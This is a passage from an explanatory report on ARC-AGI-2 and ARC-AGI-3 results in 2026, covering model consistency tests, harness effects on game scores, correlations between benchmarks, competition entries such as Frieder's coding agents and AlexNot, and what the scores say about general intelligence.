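| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 71.5% | 78.9% | 88.2% | 91.0% | 37.6% |
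| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 56.6% | 42.4% | 64.6% | 68.6% | 76.6% | 20.6% |

Models passed all five tests 25 to 52 points less often than they solved the ordinary puzzle. Their ranking also changed. Gemini and Claude were almost level on the ordinary puzzle but 21 points apart on passing all five tests. Kimi came last on the ordinary puzzle but matched Claude on passing all five tests.

Much of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with an independent 85% chance on each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. If GPT-5.4's results on the five tests were independent, it would have passed all five on 34% of tasks. It passed all five on 46.6%, because it tended to do well or badly on a task as a whole. Models' results also vary from run to run. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 tasks in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 tasks were in both groups.

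To separate inconsistency from gaps in understanding, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given the five different tests once each, and in 20.2% when given a single test five times. The difference is statistically significant but small, and without constrained generation the rates were 15.0% and 14.4%. Repeating the same kind of test would therefore have exposed most of these failures. Over ten rounds with fresh examples, GPT-5.4 failed at least one round on 15 of the 20 tasks.

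The paper's strongest evidence concerns models that had written a correct program for the rule. By the paper's counts, these models still failed constrained generation 16% of the time and inversion 10% of the time, and they misjudged 7% of the individual pairs in the classification test. These error rates are more informative than the paper's finding that the models' wrong answers agreed with their own programs only 21% of the time. Low agreement is almost bound to occur when the program is correct and the answer is wrong.

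A model that understood the rule when it solved the puzzle could still make these errors, because each test took place in a separate conversation. The model had to infer the rule again from the demonstrations, without access to the program it had written. It may have inferred the right rule one time and a wrong one another time, which would make it unreliable. The researchers also report no human scores on the five tests, so it is unknown how often people who solve a puzzle would fail one of them.

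The models had probably seen these public tasks in training, so the researchers wrote 50 new ones, called P-ARC. They estimate that the new tasks are harder than ARC-AGI-1 and easier than ARC-AGI-2, but they checked only that at least one colleague could solve each task.

| Model | Ordinary P-ARC answer | All five tests on P-ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 4% |
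| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17% | 2% |

Greater difficulty and less familiarity would both lower these scores, and the experiment can't separate their effects. In the classification test, the models accepted 47% to 71% of the wrong answers that people had made or designed, a far higher rate than for most computer-generated faults. Some of the wrong answers from people may follow another rule that also fits the demonstrations, in which case it is reasonable to accept them.

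Claude's 64% on P-ARC is close to the 68.8% that Vahdati and colleagues report for it on ARC-AGI-2, although it had one attempt per puzzle on P-ARC and two on ARC-AGI-2. The similar scores are weak evidence that its ARC-AGI-2 score didn't depend mainly on familiar puzzles.

PotARCin covers 2026 models but does not apply the five tests to ARC-AGI-2. It also uses models from early in the year at low settings, so GPT-6.2 and its contemporaries might do much better.

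### Ten test inputs instead of one

A simpler check is to give the same puzzle more test inputs. Most ARC-AGI-2 tasks have only one, so a partly correct rule may be enough to solve them. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates puzzles for ConceptARC's 16 concepts. They used it to make 1,600 new tasks with three demonstrations and ten test inputs each, and checked every task by hand.

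The best open-weight model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test inputs. It solved at least one input in 93% of tasks but all ten in only 23%. In 69% of tasks, each of the ten inputs was solved by at least one model, so the inputs were mostly solvable.

Failing one input in ten doesn't prove the model had the wrong rule. A solver with the right rule and a 90% chance of drawing each grid correctly would get all ten right only 35% of the time. But Qwen often failed several inputs in a task, which suggests it had either a partial rule or serious trouble applying the right one.

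The researchers showed that a shortage of examples was the main problem for VARC, the image-based system. A version with 18 million parameters, trained on the three demonstrations per task and without its usual test-time training, solved all ten inputs in 2% of tasks. With 24 examples per task, it did so in 58%. A large pretrained model may need far fewer examples than this small network, which learned from scratch.

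The language models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC, public since 2023, and 31% on the new tasks. They may have scored higher on the original puzzles because they had trained on them, a possibility Mondorf and colleagues can't rule out. The new tasks may also be harder, for instance because they show counts as coloured stripes laid over the input.

The same study found evidence that models do form general ideas about the puzzles. The researchers recorded Qwen's internal activity after it had read the demonstrations, and tested whether tasks that needed the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, produced similar patterns. They compared each task with two others, only one of which needed the same operation. In a middle layer of the network, the task with the same operation was the closer match 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was still 72% when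 they compared only tasks that looked alike, so visual resemblance explains little of the result.

A model that had only memorised surface patterns would be unlikely to group tasks this way. But the researchers have not shown that Qwen uses these groupings to produce its answers. They propose testing this by altering the internal pattern for one operation to see whether the model then performs another. The study includes models from 2026, but not the leading commercial ones, and it didn't use ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

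## March to December 2026: whether ARC-AGI-2 scores predicted success elsewhere

If ARC-AGI-2 measures a general ability to handle new problems, systems that score high on it should also do well on other kinds of new problems. The Foundation believes its benchmarks have already had this predictive value, and wrote at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 that the earlier versions had "predicted and tracked major AI breakthroughs" (ARC Prize, 2026). According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, OpenAI's 2024 results on ARC-AGI-1 marked the arrival of models that reason before they answer. ARC-AGI-2 scores then rose as that kind of reasoning made coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex commercially successful.

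This is evidence about the timing of progress across the whole industry. Scores on many other AI tests rose over the same period, so they would also have risen along with the success of coding agents. A stronger test would be whether individual models' ARC-AGI-2 scores predict their results on something their developers had not prepared for. ARC-AGI-3 came close to providing such a test at its launch, although three of its games had been public since July 2025.

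### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses an action, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The Foundation's standard prompt for AI models begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," and then explains only how to reply. Each game has at least six levels, and the later levels build on what the player learned in the earlier ones.

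Like ARC-AGI-2, the games assume only Core Knowledge and require the solver to infer rules. But an ARC-AGI-2 task supplies all the evidence in its demonstration pairs, while a player of these games has to gather evidence by acting, work out the goal, and plan a series of moves towards it.

The score rewards efficiency. For each level that a model completes, the Foundation compares its number of actions with a human baseline, the median among people who completed the level:

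> level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. The Foundation stops the attempt at five times the baseline to limit costs, and an unfinished level scores zero. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on.

The 100% human score on ARC-AGI-3 is a pooled figure, like the one on ARC-AGI-2. In ARC Prize's published records of the public games, people finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on those games.

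### Below 1% in spring 2026

The best model at launch was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had solved about 85% of ARC-AGI-2, then scored 0.43% in a run that cost about $10,000, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, while the models released just before and after it, Opus 4.6 and 4.8, both solved around 70% of ARC-AGI-2.

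The Foundation examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to find out what went wrong. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game and used AI coding tools to compare the models' recorded reasoning with it. A person then checked the findings.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In the game cd82, the player has to rotate a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture shown in the corner. By the sixth turn, Opus 4.7 had identified the actions for rotating and dipping, but it never combined them to copy the picture. Eight of the 11 people who tried this game finished it.

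The models also mistook the games for ones from their training data. GPT-5.5 treated one game, ls20, as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at bricks, and wasted its actions testing that idea. In other runs, models referred to Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

Models sometimes completed a level using a wrong theory of the game. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleported its character. The game is about matching shapes and pushing them, but the first level was simple enough for the wrong theory to work. On the second level, the model kept clicking on each target and never recovered. The unintended rules that Mitchell's group found in static puzzles can fail in the same way, but most ARC-AGI-2 tasks have only one test input to expose them, while in a game the next level often does.

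The models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to commit early to a wrong theory. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, often including the right one, but did not turn it into a plan.

ARC Prize gives examples of these errors and calls the first kind dominant, but it doesn't publish counts. Its evidence on GPT-5.5 also comes from extra runs in a mode designed to elicit explanations, because the model returned no reasoning in the scored runs.

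### The rise to 81.2%

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster than those on ARC-AGI-2 had. The table gives scores on the semi-private games. The standard harness carries forward only a model's own notes, while a provider adapter uses the company's software to preserve the model's reasoning as well. The December results come from Faisal, and most of the other scores come from ARC Prize.

| Released | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter |
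|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | about 85% | 0.43% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | — |
| July | Claude Opus 5, high | 88.3% | 30.2% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2's 97.7% without naming the harness, but it was presumably the adapter, since the standard score is lower.

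In July, ARC-AGI-2 scores did not predict which model would do best on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Of the three leading models that summer, GPT-5.6 scored highest on ARC-AGI-2 and lowest on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Fable-class models, which had reached 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, scored around 20% on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The three models' ARC-AGI-2 scores were within sampling error of each other, but their ARC-AGI-3 scores differed by a factor of four.

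GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.2 scored similarly on ARC-AGI-2, at 92.5% and 93.8%, but were more than 70 points apart on the games in the standard harness. ARC-AGI-2 scores were by then too close to the maximum to reflect whatever had changed between July and November.

### What the harness remembered

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved longstanding mathematical problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture, and completed the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's researchers traced much of the low score to the Foundation's testing software, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest material once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 grids, and many levels take more turns than that.

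OpenAI changed two settings so that the software kept the reasoning and summarised old material. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much output.

Sol's 38.3% came from the public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones on which Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in the Foundation's tests. In the standard harness, Sol's semi-private score was 58% of its public score. If the same ratio held with the new settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5.

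The Foundation partly accepted OpenAI's objection. The Decoder reports that Chollet considers it fair to use settings available to every customer, but not software that contains knowledge of the benchmark. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue" but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs are public.

Software designed for the games can greatly change a model's score. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Their software has the model write the game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it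 to plan. When Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, they ran Fable 5 and kept the better result. Such a score partly reflects the choices of the people who designed the procedure, as with the Poetiq harness on ARC-AGI-2.

A provider adapter gives away much less about the games. It still raised GPT-6 Astra's scores sharply, because remembering earlier work helped the model more than thinking longer about each move. In ARC Prize's tests with the standard harness, raising reasoning effort from medium to max lifted Astra's score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the adapter, the scores at those settings were 98.4% and 98.6%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the adapter run scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none.

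TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the tests used different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, still a very large rise in two months.

The adapter score seems more informative than the standard one about whether a model can learn a new game, since human testers also remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

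### Why strong puzzle solvers failed at first

The low scores could reflect the scoring rule, the missing memory or a real failure to transfer ability from static puzzles to games.

The scoring rule can give a moderately successful model a score near zero. Opus 4.7 cleared the first of eight levels in the game ar25 and earned 0.15% for the game. Completing that level at human speed would have earned 2.8%, which implies that the model took about 4.3 times as many actions as the baseline. But slow play alone cannot explain the spring results. A model that completed every level at the slowest permitted pace would score 4%, about nine times GPT-5.5's 0.43%. GPT-5.5 must therefore have failed levels worth at least 89% of the total. Even without the squaring, its score could have been no higher than 2.2%.

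The rule could have mattered more in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored 7.8% if it had completed every level with 3.6 times as many actions as people. But unfinished levels accounted for most of the points lost on the public games. After Opus 5's release, AI models had between them finished only six of the 25 games under official conditions.

Missing memory is a better explanation for part of the gap. It could have caused some of the errors in the 160 runs, since a model that loses its reasoning after each move would struggle to stick to a plan or build on a discovery. But if better memory had tripled GPT-5.5's score, as it did Sol's, the score would still have been only 1.3%. Memory alone could explain the failure only if its effect on GPT-5.5 was many times larger than that. Missing memory also does not explain the wrong theories that Opus 4.7 formed within the first few dozen moves.

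Poor transfer therefore remains a large part of the explanation for the spring scores. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this happens because reasoning models do well where their training covers the subject and they can check their answers exactly. ARC-AGI-2 meets both conditions, because models have trained on many similar puzzles and can test a rule on the demonstrations. Mathematics and programming often meet them too, which would explain how Sol could solve an open mathematical problem and still fail at simple games. An unfamiliar game gives little feedback until the player reaches the end of a level. If this explanation is right, a high ARC-AGI-2 score should predict success better on problems with checkable answers than on problems where the solver must first discover the goal.

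### Gains on a different set of games

The models of late 2026 did well on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. They may have become better at learning in general, or their developers may have trained them on similar games once the format was public. Opus 5 was the first of these models to improve by a large margin, and Anthropic has not explained why it did.

Witness, a private benchmark created by Guanghan Ning, helps to distinguish the two possibilities. It tests models on interactive puzzle games separate from the Foundation's. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 and improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of a particular type.

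Greg Kamradt of the Foundation replied that one poor result on an unusual game might be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scored far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3. The gain therefore carried over in part to other games, though some of it was probably specific to ARC-AGI-3 or similar games.

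Witness also provides a small test of whether ARC-AGI-2 scores predict success elsewhere. Opus 5, Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had statistically equal scores on its games, although Kimi K3 had solved only 60.4% of ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles and the other two about 90%. With only three models, this result could easily be an exception.

Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56% and came second on ARC-AGI-2, while Fields Model won ARC-AGI-2 and came second on ARC-AGI-3. But teams submitted separate entries to the two contests, so the overlap may only mean that the same developers were good at building systems for both.

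### Correlations between benchmarks

Across a wider range of models, those that score higher on ARC-AGI-2 also tend to score higher on ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation's results page lists both scores for 19 models released between July and November 2026. The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. This figure is approximate because the ARC-AGI-3 column appears to list each model's best result, whichever harness produced it.

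A low ARC-AGI-2 score was a fairly reliable sign of a low score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but a high score was a poor guide to the result. None of the nine models below 83% on ARC-AGI-2 scored much above 10% on the games, while the ten models above that level scored anywhere from 7.8% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small were released less than six weeks apart and had similar ARC-AGI-2 scores, 83.9% and 81.7%, but they scored 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Different harnesses may explain part of this 28-fold difference, but probably not all of it.

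High correlations are normal among AI benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. It found a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and the individual benchmarks, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96. These figures are somewhat inflated because each benchmark contributes to the index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* still shows that a single number per model predicts most of its results on 39 benchmarks.

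Psychologists have long found a similar pattern in people, where those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the same kind of analysis to AI, treating 39 models as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests. Krakauer stresses that general intelligence, in the psychologists' sense, refers to correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. A model's high scores on many tests therefore would not establish a general factor.

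A high correlation between two tests also doesn't establish that they draw on the same ability. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, and that newer models were usually trained with more computation. An example with six invented models shows how strong this effect can be.

| Model | Release year | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2024 | 5% | 15% |
| 2 | 2024 | 10% | 10% |
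| 3 | 2024 | 15% | 5% |
| 4 | 2026 | 75% | 85% |
| 5 | 2026 | 80% | 80% |
| 6 | 2026 | 85% | 75% |

Across all six models, the correlation between the tests is 0.97, but only because models generally improved between 2024 and 2026. Among models from the same year, the correlation is −1, so models that score higher on test A score lower on test B.

Companies can also create a correlation by training for many tests at once. A well-funded company might buy training data for grid puzzles, games and programming, and its models would lead on all three even if training on one did not improve performance on the others. Correlations also depend on which models are compared. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that earlier studies found one, two or three underlying abilities in language models, and attributes the disagreement mainly to differences in the models and benchmarks they used.

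An experiment could test whether the benchmark scores correlate because both depend on a shared ability or because models improved on both over the same period. Researchers would train one copy of a model on ARC-like puzzles and give another copy the same amount of unrelated training, then test both on games that neither the developer nor the model had seen. If the puzzle-trained copy played better, the puzzles would have taught it something that transfers to new games. If only its ARC-AGI-2 score rose, something else would have to explain the correlation.

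## December 2026: open systems pass 85% on the private tasks

The Foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, entering as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private set, or 109.5 out of 120 tasks. Three other teams passed 85%, Faisal reports, and Tufa Labs took second place. In 2025, NVARC had won with 24.03%, or just under 29 tasks. Entries ran on the same hardware for 12 hours in both years, so extra computing power during the run doesn't explain the rise.

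Across the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 contests, 8,466 teams made 98,208 entries. Researchers submitted 708 papers, up from the 90 that Chollet and colleagues counted in 2025. The four teams above 85% shared the $150,000 bonus. According to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), Chen also won the Grand Prize, the first awarded in the competition's history. Chen's prizes for the score and the written account came to about $450,000.

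The order of the top four teams is uncertain because their scores, all between 85% and 91.25%, differ by at most 7.5 tasks. Even if Chen's program led another by seven tasks, the difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the other program solved at most one task that Chen's missed.

The best of several scores also tends to be partly due to luck. If four programs could each solve 88% of such tasks, and each were tested on a separate random set of 120, the highest score would average about 91%. Scores differ less when programs are tested on the same tasks, but Chen's program might still do slightly worse on new ones.

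Commercial models had reached 85% about four months before the contest closed on 2 November. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July, but it was tested on the semi-private set and without the competition's limits on computation.

### A team of coding agents

Faisal credits the year's overall progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but doesn't describe Chen's method. More is known about the system Frieder describes, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private set. It may not have been one of the four above 85% on the private set, because a drop of 2.3 points would have put it below 85%, and the top three teams of 2025 all dropped by more than that between the two sets.

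Frieder's system treats each task as a programming job:

1. Several agents, all running the same language model, start on the task independently. Each has its own workspace, where it can save files and run code.
2. Each agent writes a program that turns input grids into output grids, and tests it.
3. A component called the refiner inspects the agents' solutions and revises the candidate outputs.
4. The system submits two grids for each test input, as the rules require.

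The workspaces are separate, so one agent's wrong rule can't affect the others. The refiner is useful because a program can reproduce every demonstration and still fail on the test input, as 22 of 98 programs did in the experiment with Qwen3.8-27B.

The two-by-two task, in which the one coloured cell fills the grid, shows how this could help. One agent's program might copy the colour in the left-hand column, while another's copies the only colour present. Both reproduce all three demonstrations, but on the test input the first produces a black grid and the second a green one. A refiner that receives both answers has a reason to compare the rules, whereas a single agent would have stopped once its program passed the demonstrations.

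The agents run on Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, with an open model in place of OpenAI's own. Much of the software they use to write and run code is therefore general-purpose rather than written for ARC.

### Fitting the model onto four GPUs

The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, is a mixture of experts. Each of its layers contains hundreds of small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. This saves computation because only those few run, but the computer still has to store them all.

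Frieder gives the model's size as 176 billion parameters. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, a paper by researchers who entered the same model, gives 125 billion, with 6 billion active for each token. At the common precision of 16 bits per parameter, the model would need 352 gigabytes of memory at the first size and 250 at the second. The four GPUs have 24 gigabytes each, or 96 in all.

Frieder and the rest of the team combined three ways of shrinking it:

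- Expert pruning removes some of the experts altogether.
- Three-bit quantization rounds the parameters of the remaining experts so coarsely that each needs only three bits, enough to distinguish eight values. Applied to all 176 billion parameters, this would reduce 352 gigabytes to 66.
- Quantization-aware distillation trains the compressed model to imitate a more precise one, which recovers some of the accuracy lost in rounding.

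*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes cutting the model from 512 experts per layer to 384 and then to 296. For the first cut, each expert's score was the weight the router gave it multiplied by the size of its output, averaged over the tokens it received. An expert that the router rarely uses can score well if it has a large effect when used. Removing experts based only on how often the router used them made the model less accurate.

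Pruning also frees GPU memory, so more agents can run at once. While an agent works, the GPUs store a record of everything it has read and written, called the key-value cache. With all 512 experts, the cache could hold 550,000 tokens across all sessions. With 384 experts it could hold 1.39 million, and with 296 experts and a more compact cache, 1.96 million. If each session used 60,000 tokens, the number that could run at once would rise from 9 to 32.

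Frieder's team saved GPU memory in another way, by moving part of this record into the computer's ordinary memory. The software also keeps each session's state while an agent's program runs, because the model might otherwise have to reprocess the whole session each time a result came back. A small second model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than producing them one by one. The team trained this small model on records of the agents' work.

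Those records contain the exact tokens the agents wrote and the probability the model assigned to each, so the team could also use them for offline reinforcement learning. This method trains a model on past sessions to make successful behaviour more likely. One of the entries the team selected for ARC-AGI-2 used weights trained this way.

### What the component tests show

Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result and that top scores come from many complementary choices. A comparison with *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* supports part of this. That paper reports a score of 56.67% on the semi-private set with the same base model and hardware, and also with a tool for checking programs. That is 68 tasks, about 37 fewer than Frieder's system solved, so the base model alone did not determine the score. The two systems differ in how they compress, train and organise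 the model, so the comparison can't identify which choice mattered most.

The same researchers also compared three base models under competition conditions. All the scores in the table come from the semi-private set.

| Model and preparation | Score |
|---|---|
| NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model, as released | 29.0% (average) |
| The same model, with further training on 1,920 records of real tasks | 31.7% (average) |
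| The same further training, with better use of the four GPUs | 33.1% (average) |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with fine-tuning and improved scheduling and checking | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, pruned, with program checking | 56.7% |

NVARC's model had trained on millions of puzzle samples, yet the two general reasoning models beat it by 11 and 24 points. Changing the base model raised the score more than any further training of NVARC's model did. Part of the rise between the 2025 and 2026 competitions therefore probably came from companies' progress in training general models.

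More synthetic puzzles did not help NVARC's model. The researchers generated 95,993 tasks from 12,000 rules. To ensure quality, their software accepted a rule only if it behaved differently from every other accepted rule on a fixed set of grids, and a task only if none of 12 simple shortcuts, such as copying the input or swapping one colour, solved it. A version of the model trained on all these tasks as well as the real ones scored 28.6%, about three points below the version trained on real tasks alone.

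One possible reason is that the new puzzles differed from those in ARC-AGI-2. Their typical input had 750 cells, compared with 361 in the public evaluation set, and only 10% of their input-output pairs had grids of the same dimensions, compared with 70% in that set. NVARC's model had also trained on a very large number of synthetic puzzles already, so it may have had little to gain from more.

### Small networks trained from scratch

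Some systems did not use a pretrained language model. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. NVARC's model has about 50 times as many parameters, and the best run of its improved version scored 34.86%. The two scores are effectively level, since they differ by only one task.

This is far above the scores of other small networks that began with random weights. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) presents a revised Tiny Recursive Model that scored 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, half a point above the original. The paper also cites URM, a related system that reached 16.0% with a larger network and twice as many passes through the training data.

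Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that learned from ARC's public tasks in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. Like the Tiny Recursive Model, it trained on the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks and gave each task a learned label. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

Differences between the test sets are unlikely to explain the gap between 8% and 36%, because the designers matched the sets for difficulty. The larger network may have had a better design, or it may have been trained on far more puzzles. A network trained from scratch starts without knowledge from earlier training, but it can still be trained on any number of synthetic puzzles. The score alone therefore isn't enough to show that this network is an efficient learner in Chollet's sense.

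### AlexNot

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a program that uses no neural network. Like CompressARC, it looks for a short description of a task, but it searches through programs instead of training a network. It scores each candidate program by adding its complexity and its errors, and looks for the lowest total.

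The two-by-two task shows how the balance works. Suppose each instruction costs two points and each wrong cell in the demonstration outputs costs one.

| Candidate program | Instructions | Wrong cells | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the grid unchanged | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Fill the grid with the top-left cell's colour | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Fill the grid with the only colour that isn't black | 3 | 0 | 6 |

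The third program is the longest but has the lowest total cost.

AlexNot uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters candidate programs and keeps the better ones. Counting errors helps the search because it ranks nearly correct programs, which small changes can improve, above hopeless ones. Pattern-matchers based on Core Knowledge guide the search towards promising programs. Researchers can read the resulting program to check directly whether AlexNot found the intended rule, which is much harder with a neural network.

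AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation set, or 16 tasks, at an estimated $0.000035 per task. Case and Danger compare this with the top three private scores of 2025, the lowest of which was 12.64%, and point out that AlexNot was over 5,000 times cheaper. The accuracy comparison favors AlexNot, because its developers could study the public tasks while building it, and nobody outside the Foundation's small circle can study the private ones. AlexNot still improved greatly on Icecuber, the search program from 2020, which scored 1.6% on the semi-private set. But the cost per task doesn't account for the good deal of human insight into ARC puzzles that is built into the pattern-matchers.

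On the competition's hardware, AlexNot finished all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes. Case and Danger used the remaining time to run NVARC's 2025 system, and the combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, which uses the semi-private set. They take this as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together than separately.

The gain is too small to establish that. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports that NVARC's released model alone averaged 28.96%, with a standard deviation of 1.94 points across identical runs. The combined score is only 1.3 standard deviations above that average, so a lucky run could explain the gain. If AlexNot had solved 13.33% of the hidden tasks independently of NVARC, and every correct answer had been kept, the combination would have scored about 38%. The actual score was lower, so either AlexNot did worse than 13.33% on the hidden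 tasks, or it mostly solved the same ones as NVARC, or the combination discarded some correct answers.

### What offline testing rules out

A leak can't easily explain a high private score under competition rules, because the programs run offline, AI companies never receive the private tasks, and teams see only semi-private scores during the contest.

The rules also limit spending during the run. The solver described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) had the highest verified score of any system in February 2026, with 72.9% on the semi-private set at $38.99 per task. A competition run costs about 21 cents per task, less than 1/180 as much, and Chen's program scored 18 points higher on the private set.

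But the rules don't limit training before the run, so they don't prevent knowledge overfitting, in which a model scores higher because it has trained on a lot of similar material. By the deadline, the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks had been online for a little over 19 months. A developer could have trained a base model on them and on any number of imitations, and a team could then have trained that model further, as Frieder's team did with its agents' records.

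The table compares the systems by their starting point. "Semi-private" includes scores from the competition's public leaderboard.

| System | Pretrained language model | Test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen (Fields Model) | Not reported | Private | 91.25% |
| Frieder's coding agents | Yes | Semi-private | 87.22% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* | Yes | Semi-private | 56.67% |
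| Network with 76 million parameters | No | Semi-private | 35.69% |
| AlexNot combined with NVARC | Yes, in NVARC | Semi-private | 31.53% |
| NVARC, 2025 winner | Yes | Private | 24.03% |
| AlexNot | No | Public evaluation | 13.33% |
| Simpler Tiny Recursive Model | No | Public evaluation | 8.3% |

None of the systems known to lack a pretrained language model passed 36%, so pretraining seems to matter a great deal. It could help by giving a model practice with ARC-like puzzles or by teaching programming and careful reasoning, which are useful on many problems. Frieder's system depends heavily on programming, so at least some of its success probably comes from a general skill, but the score doesn't show how much comes from familiarity with the puzzles.

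Because the winning solutions are open source and run offline, researchers could investigate this by repeating the symbol test that Mitchell's group gave GPT-5.2. They could also swap in a base model whose training ended before March 2025, when the ARC-AGI-2 tasks came out, although an older model would probably also reason less well. Outsiders can't swap the base model in a commercial service.

### Saturation

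Faisal calls ARC-AGI-2 "effectively saturated". The Foundation had already decided to retire it from Kaggle after 2026 and is preparing ARC-AGI-4. Chen's program missed the equivalent of 10.5 private tasks, and GPT-6.2 missed the equivalent of five semi-private ones. With so few failures, 120 tasks are not enough to rank the leaders. To distinguish a system that can solve 92% of such tasks from one that can solve 95%, researchers would need to test each on about 520 tasks, assuming separate random samples and observed scores that matched those rates.

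Systems that learn only from ARC's own small collection of tasks still score far below the maximum, so the benchmark can still measure their progress. Vakde uses it this way and considers it unsaturated as a test of data efficiency, excluding language models and systems that rely on large amounts of synthetic data or built-in human assumptions. Even URM, which has a larger network and trains for longer, fails more than four-fifths of the tasks.

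## 2019 to 2026: the argument over what a score says about general intelligence

A score such as Chen's 91.25% is the percentage of correct grids. Drawing a conclusion about general intelligence from it takes three inferences, each relying on an assumption that the score alone can't confirm.

| From | To | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grids | Inferring new rules | The system worked out the rules from the demonstrations, and they were new to it and its developers |
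| Inferring new rules | Fluid intelligence | The system can do the same with problems that look nothing like coloured grids |
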